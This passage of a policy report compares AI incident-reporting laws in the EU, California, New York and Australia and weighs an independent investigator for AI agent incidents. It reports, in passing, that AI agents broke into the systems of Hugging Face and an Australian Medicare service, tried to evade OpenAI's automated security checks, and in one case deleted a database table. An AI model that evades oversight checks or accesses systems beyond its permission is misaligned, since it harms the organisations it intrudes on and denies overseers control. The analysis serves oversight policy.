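US federal law does not require companies to report incidents like the one in July. The Indian Express quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, as saying after that incident that such reporting was still voluntary. California and the European Union do have reporting rules for AI, and New York's take effect in January 2027, but all of them leave large gaps.

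In the table, a frontier model is one whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers can sign it to show how they meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports, and to whom | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | Large frontier developers, to the state |
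| Trigger | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Close to California's |
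| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach; then updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Required content | An initial report, which may be incomplete; an investigation follows | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, response and root cause analysis | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved | Date, why the incident qualifies and a short description |
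| In force in December 2026? | Not in practice; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Yes, for signatories | Yes, since January 2026 | No; from January 1, 2027 |
| Internal tests covered? | Mostly not; tests in real-world conditions are | Unclear for models not yet on the market | Yes, if a trigger is met | Probably, on similar terms |

The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow the reporting triggers are. It injured nobody and fell far short of California's threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. It could still qualify as deception, because the agents tried to evade OpenAI's automated security checks. But California counts deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and excludes tests designed to bring it out. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the exclusion may not apply,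 though a lawyer could argue either side.

In Europe, a company would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. If that period began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report was due by July 25. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before they go on the market, which may exclude the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, was already public, so the duty to report might depend on that smaller group of agents.

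The Medicare break-in probably wouldn't trigger any of these rules. Laws on personal data breaches wouldn't cover it either if, as OpenAI found, the agent opened no personal records. All four sets of rules require reports to a regulator. None clearly requires an AI developer to notify the organisation its agent broke into, and the failure to do that mattered most in the Australian case.

### Who has to find the cause?

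The Code of Practice is the only one of the four that expressly calls for a root cause analysis. The analysis should describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Article 73 requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. California and New York ask for a plain description of what happened.

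None of them prescribes a method for finding the cause, so a developer could report, without replaying the run to check, that the model misread its instructions. Regulators probably shouldn't prescribe one yet, because incidents range from a deleted database table to a break-in by hundreds of agents. But they could ask how the developer tested the stated cause and what other causes it ruled out.

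Article 73 has one useful rule about evidence. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If this rule had applied to the shop, its engineers could still have disabled the agent's password immediately, but they would have had to keep the old settings file and scaffold unchanged.

### Australia's plan

Australia intends to close some of these gaps. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. They include mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", in the Prime Minister's words (CNA, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). That trigger is much broader than California's because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. A new regulator would be able to impose penalties.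 The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, so as of December 2026 notification is still voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome a legal duty.

A broad reporting trigger could overwhelm officials. OpenAI has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If it had to report every run in which an agent did something unintended, officials might get thousands of reports a week and be as slow to read them as Services Australia was to read its inbox. The law will need a threshold, such as any unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control. The Medicare agent's actions would meet that threshold even though they did little harm.

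A parliamentary committee went further in its final report. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the committee wants evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI laboratories and clear deadlines for incident reports. It also recommends barring regulators from basing a penalty on information that a company had to report. Regulators could still penalize the company using evidence from their own separate investigation.

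This seems a fair exchange. Without such protection, a company's lawyers will advise it to report as little and as late as the law permits. The drawback is that a regulator may find it hard to prove where its evidence came from. In the Medicare case, officials looked at their own logs only because OpenAI emailed them.

### What public databases can support

Anyone without access to a company's records can use public collections of incidents. In the AI Incident Database, editors group published reports, mostly news stories, by the event they describe. The OECD's incident monitor uses software to find and sort news articles. Both are useful for finding precedents. For example, before the shop gives an agent access to its database, an engineer can spend an hour reading about agents that deleted other companies' databases.

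Incident databases that rely on press coverage are a poor source for rates and trends. Suppose there are 200 incidents in one year and the press covers 10% of them, so the database gains 20 entries. The next year there are only 100 incidents, but the press covers 40% of them after a famous case. The database gains 40 entries, twice as many as the year before, even though the number of incidents halved.

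Press coverage also misses incidents that only the developer knows about. A collection built from news stories could not have included the Medicare break-in until the Prime Minister spoke about it in late September, three months after it happened. News stories have probably also missed incidents at many of the other organisations that OpenAI has notified. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for a METR report that documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That figure still doesn't show how often incidents happen, because nobody has published how many runs it came from.

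Causes are even harder to determine, because a news story rarely includes the full prompt, the model's exact version or the credential the agent used. An entry can record that an agent deleted a database, and can usually also record what the company and the customer each said about why, so an analyst who counts causes across such entries is mostly counting companies' explanations.

Confidential reports to regulators could be an improvement, but outsiders will see little of them. California exempts its incident reports from public records requests and plans to publish an anonymised summary each year. Regulators could help by also publishing how many runs the reporting companies had carried out.

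### Should AI have its own accident investigator?

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) writes the official findings, not the company that built or flew the aircraft. The NTSB can demand records and testimony. Airlines and manufacturers send specialists to help gather facts, but NTSB staff do the analysis. The NTSB can't fine anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less to fear from talking.

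METR has a more modest proposal, in which AI companies would log incidents systematically and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers should be able to run the models involved and examine training data. This could begin immediately if companies agreed, but its weakness is that they would have to agree to each investigation and its scope.

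A public body would not have to ask for access, but it might be unable to do much with its powers. Aircraft investigators can examine wreckage in a hangar, and the type of aircraft stays in service for decades. After an agent incident, the evidence is on the developer's computers, and the people who understand the model work for the developer. Reading 1,300 transcripts took an enormous amount of computing power and a version of the developer's model with its filters off. A government office with thirty staff would depend on the company for nearly everything, and the company would have replaced the model by the time the office learned how it worked. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian Computer Society asked where the qualified investigators for Australia's plan would come from.

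In 2022 the US created the Cyber Safety Review Board for computer security, loosely modelled on the NTSB but without the power to compel evidence. The board published a report in 2024 that severely criticized Microsoft's security. In January 2025 the government dismissed all its members while another investigation was under way.

But aviation investigators depend on manufacturers too, since Boeing's engineers know a Boeing rudder better than anyone at the NTSB does. The NTSB is independent because it decides what to examine and publishes without permission, two powers that METR and Redwood lacked. In July, a body with those powers could have asked for the transcripts from July 19, kept a copy of the locked model for supervised tests, and required OpenAI to supply the computing power. It could also have borrowed analysts from METR or Redwood, who would not have had to worry about whether OpenAI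 would invite them back. The history of the Cyber Safety Review Board is a reason to write these powers and fixed terms of office into law.

This reply is convincing about access but less so about speed. The inquiry into the 1994 USAir crash took more than four years, which is longer than any AI model stays in use. An investigator for AI agents would have to publish preliminary findings within weeks and take on only a few cases a year, so the shop would have to investigate an event like its deleted table itself.

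It would also need agreements between countries. Under international aviation rules, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built have a right to take part. Under similar rules, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare break-in, and American investigators would have joined it with access to OpenAI's records. Instead, Australia's signals intelligence agency had to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, and the first appointment was five days away.
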